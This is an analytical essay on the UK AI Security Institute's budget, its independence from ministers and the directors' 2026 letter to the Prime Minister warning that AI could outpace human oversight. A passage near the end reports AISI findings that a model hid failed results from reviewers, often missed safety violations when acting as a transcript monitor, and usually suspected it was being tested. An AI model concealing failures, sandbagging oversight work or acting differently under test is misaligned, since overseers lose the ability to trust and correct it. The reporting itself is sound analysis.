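Ministers can also control AISI through its budget, and so far they have mostly used this power in its favour. In October 2026 the government promised AISI an extra £120 million, nearly twice its existing annual budget of £66 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers also promised £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. By then AISI had served three prime ministers from two parties, and none had tried to close it.

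The extra money came as more politicians were asking for laws. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government rejected the idea as the wrong approach. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control.

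AISI took a softer line on the same day. In its October paper, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it wanted to work with developers on good practice that might later become formal standards, and was not seeking to impose requirements on them. This may be sensible, since AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. But its staff are civil servants, who have to support the current government's policy, so readers could not tell whether AISI's experts thought voluntary standards were enough or were keeping to the government's position.

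Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with AI development in the United States and China, but thought its position was delicate. A company may be less open with an adviser that could soon help to enforce the law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a different change that would make AISI less dependent on early access to models. AISI could set the standard that British testing firms must meet to work on critical infrastructure, and help those firms grow. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

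Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. When the Cabinet Office announced this, Narayan thanked her for building up AISI and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Burnham had an adviser who knew as much about AISI's tests as almost anyone, but she was also helping to attract the AI industry to Britain while leading technical work on its risks. Nothing suggests that she softened a test result, though a body with stricter rules on independence would probably not have let one person hold both jobs.

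### The directors' letter to Burnham

AISI's defenders can reply that ministers listen to it because it is close to them. The best documented case began on Sunday 29 November 2026, when AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter.

de Zoete and Burnikell told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. AI might eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, though the directors were very unsure how far the process would go. They also said that nobody knew how to make a model behave consistently as its developers intended. Existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and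 there was no reliable evidence that they would work on much more capable systems.

The directors worried most that these two trends would reinforce each other. As AI systems took over more of AI development, people would have less time to assess each new model and might be less able to monitor it. The directors concluded that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

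Some of the evidence came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. AISI could not easily have produced such figures itself, so it depends on companies for information as well as for models.

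AISI could check companies' claims against its own tests. According to Faisal, AISI found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had hidden failed results from reviewers. When AISI asked the model to check transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested. These findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which had signed an agreement with the British government and whose goodwill AISI needed. They are some of the best evidence that AISI's closeness to companies has not stopped it from reporting unfavourable results.

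Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham said his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute", his conversations with AI companies and talks with other leaders. He called for an international agreement on human control of AI, openness from developers, independent checks on how they manage risks, and the use of AI for public benefit. He also credited Sunak, a Conservative, with creating AISI.

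*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham would chair. It said AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 group of large economies met in Miami in December, and that other countries could use AISI's expertise. Burnham hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosted the G20 leaders in November 2027.

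Other events had pushed him in this direction. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. The Commons committee had published its list of gaps 12 days before he spoke, and Byrne pointed out that Burnham's principles echoed many of the committee's. Hackers, probably using AI, had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, so people outside government had access to him too.

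AISI's letter therefore probably affected the timing and strength of what Burnham said more than the direction of his policy. A warning from a charity might also have reached him, but he could not as easily have asked the charity to draft Britain's proposals. So far the results are a committee and a set of diplomatic aims, not a new law. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought that even the timetable could change dramatically.

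The letter is weaker evidence of AISI's independence, because Burnham asked AISI to publish it and its warning supported a campaign he was already planning. A prime minister who wanted to reassure investors might have kept the same letter private. AISI has disclosed at least one embarrassing finding. In August it reported that its own cyber tests had affected real people and organisations, but this mainly embarrassed AISI itself. Its independence would face a harder test if it found serious faults in an AI system that ministers had just bought for hospitals or benefit offices, and no such case is publicly known.
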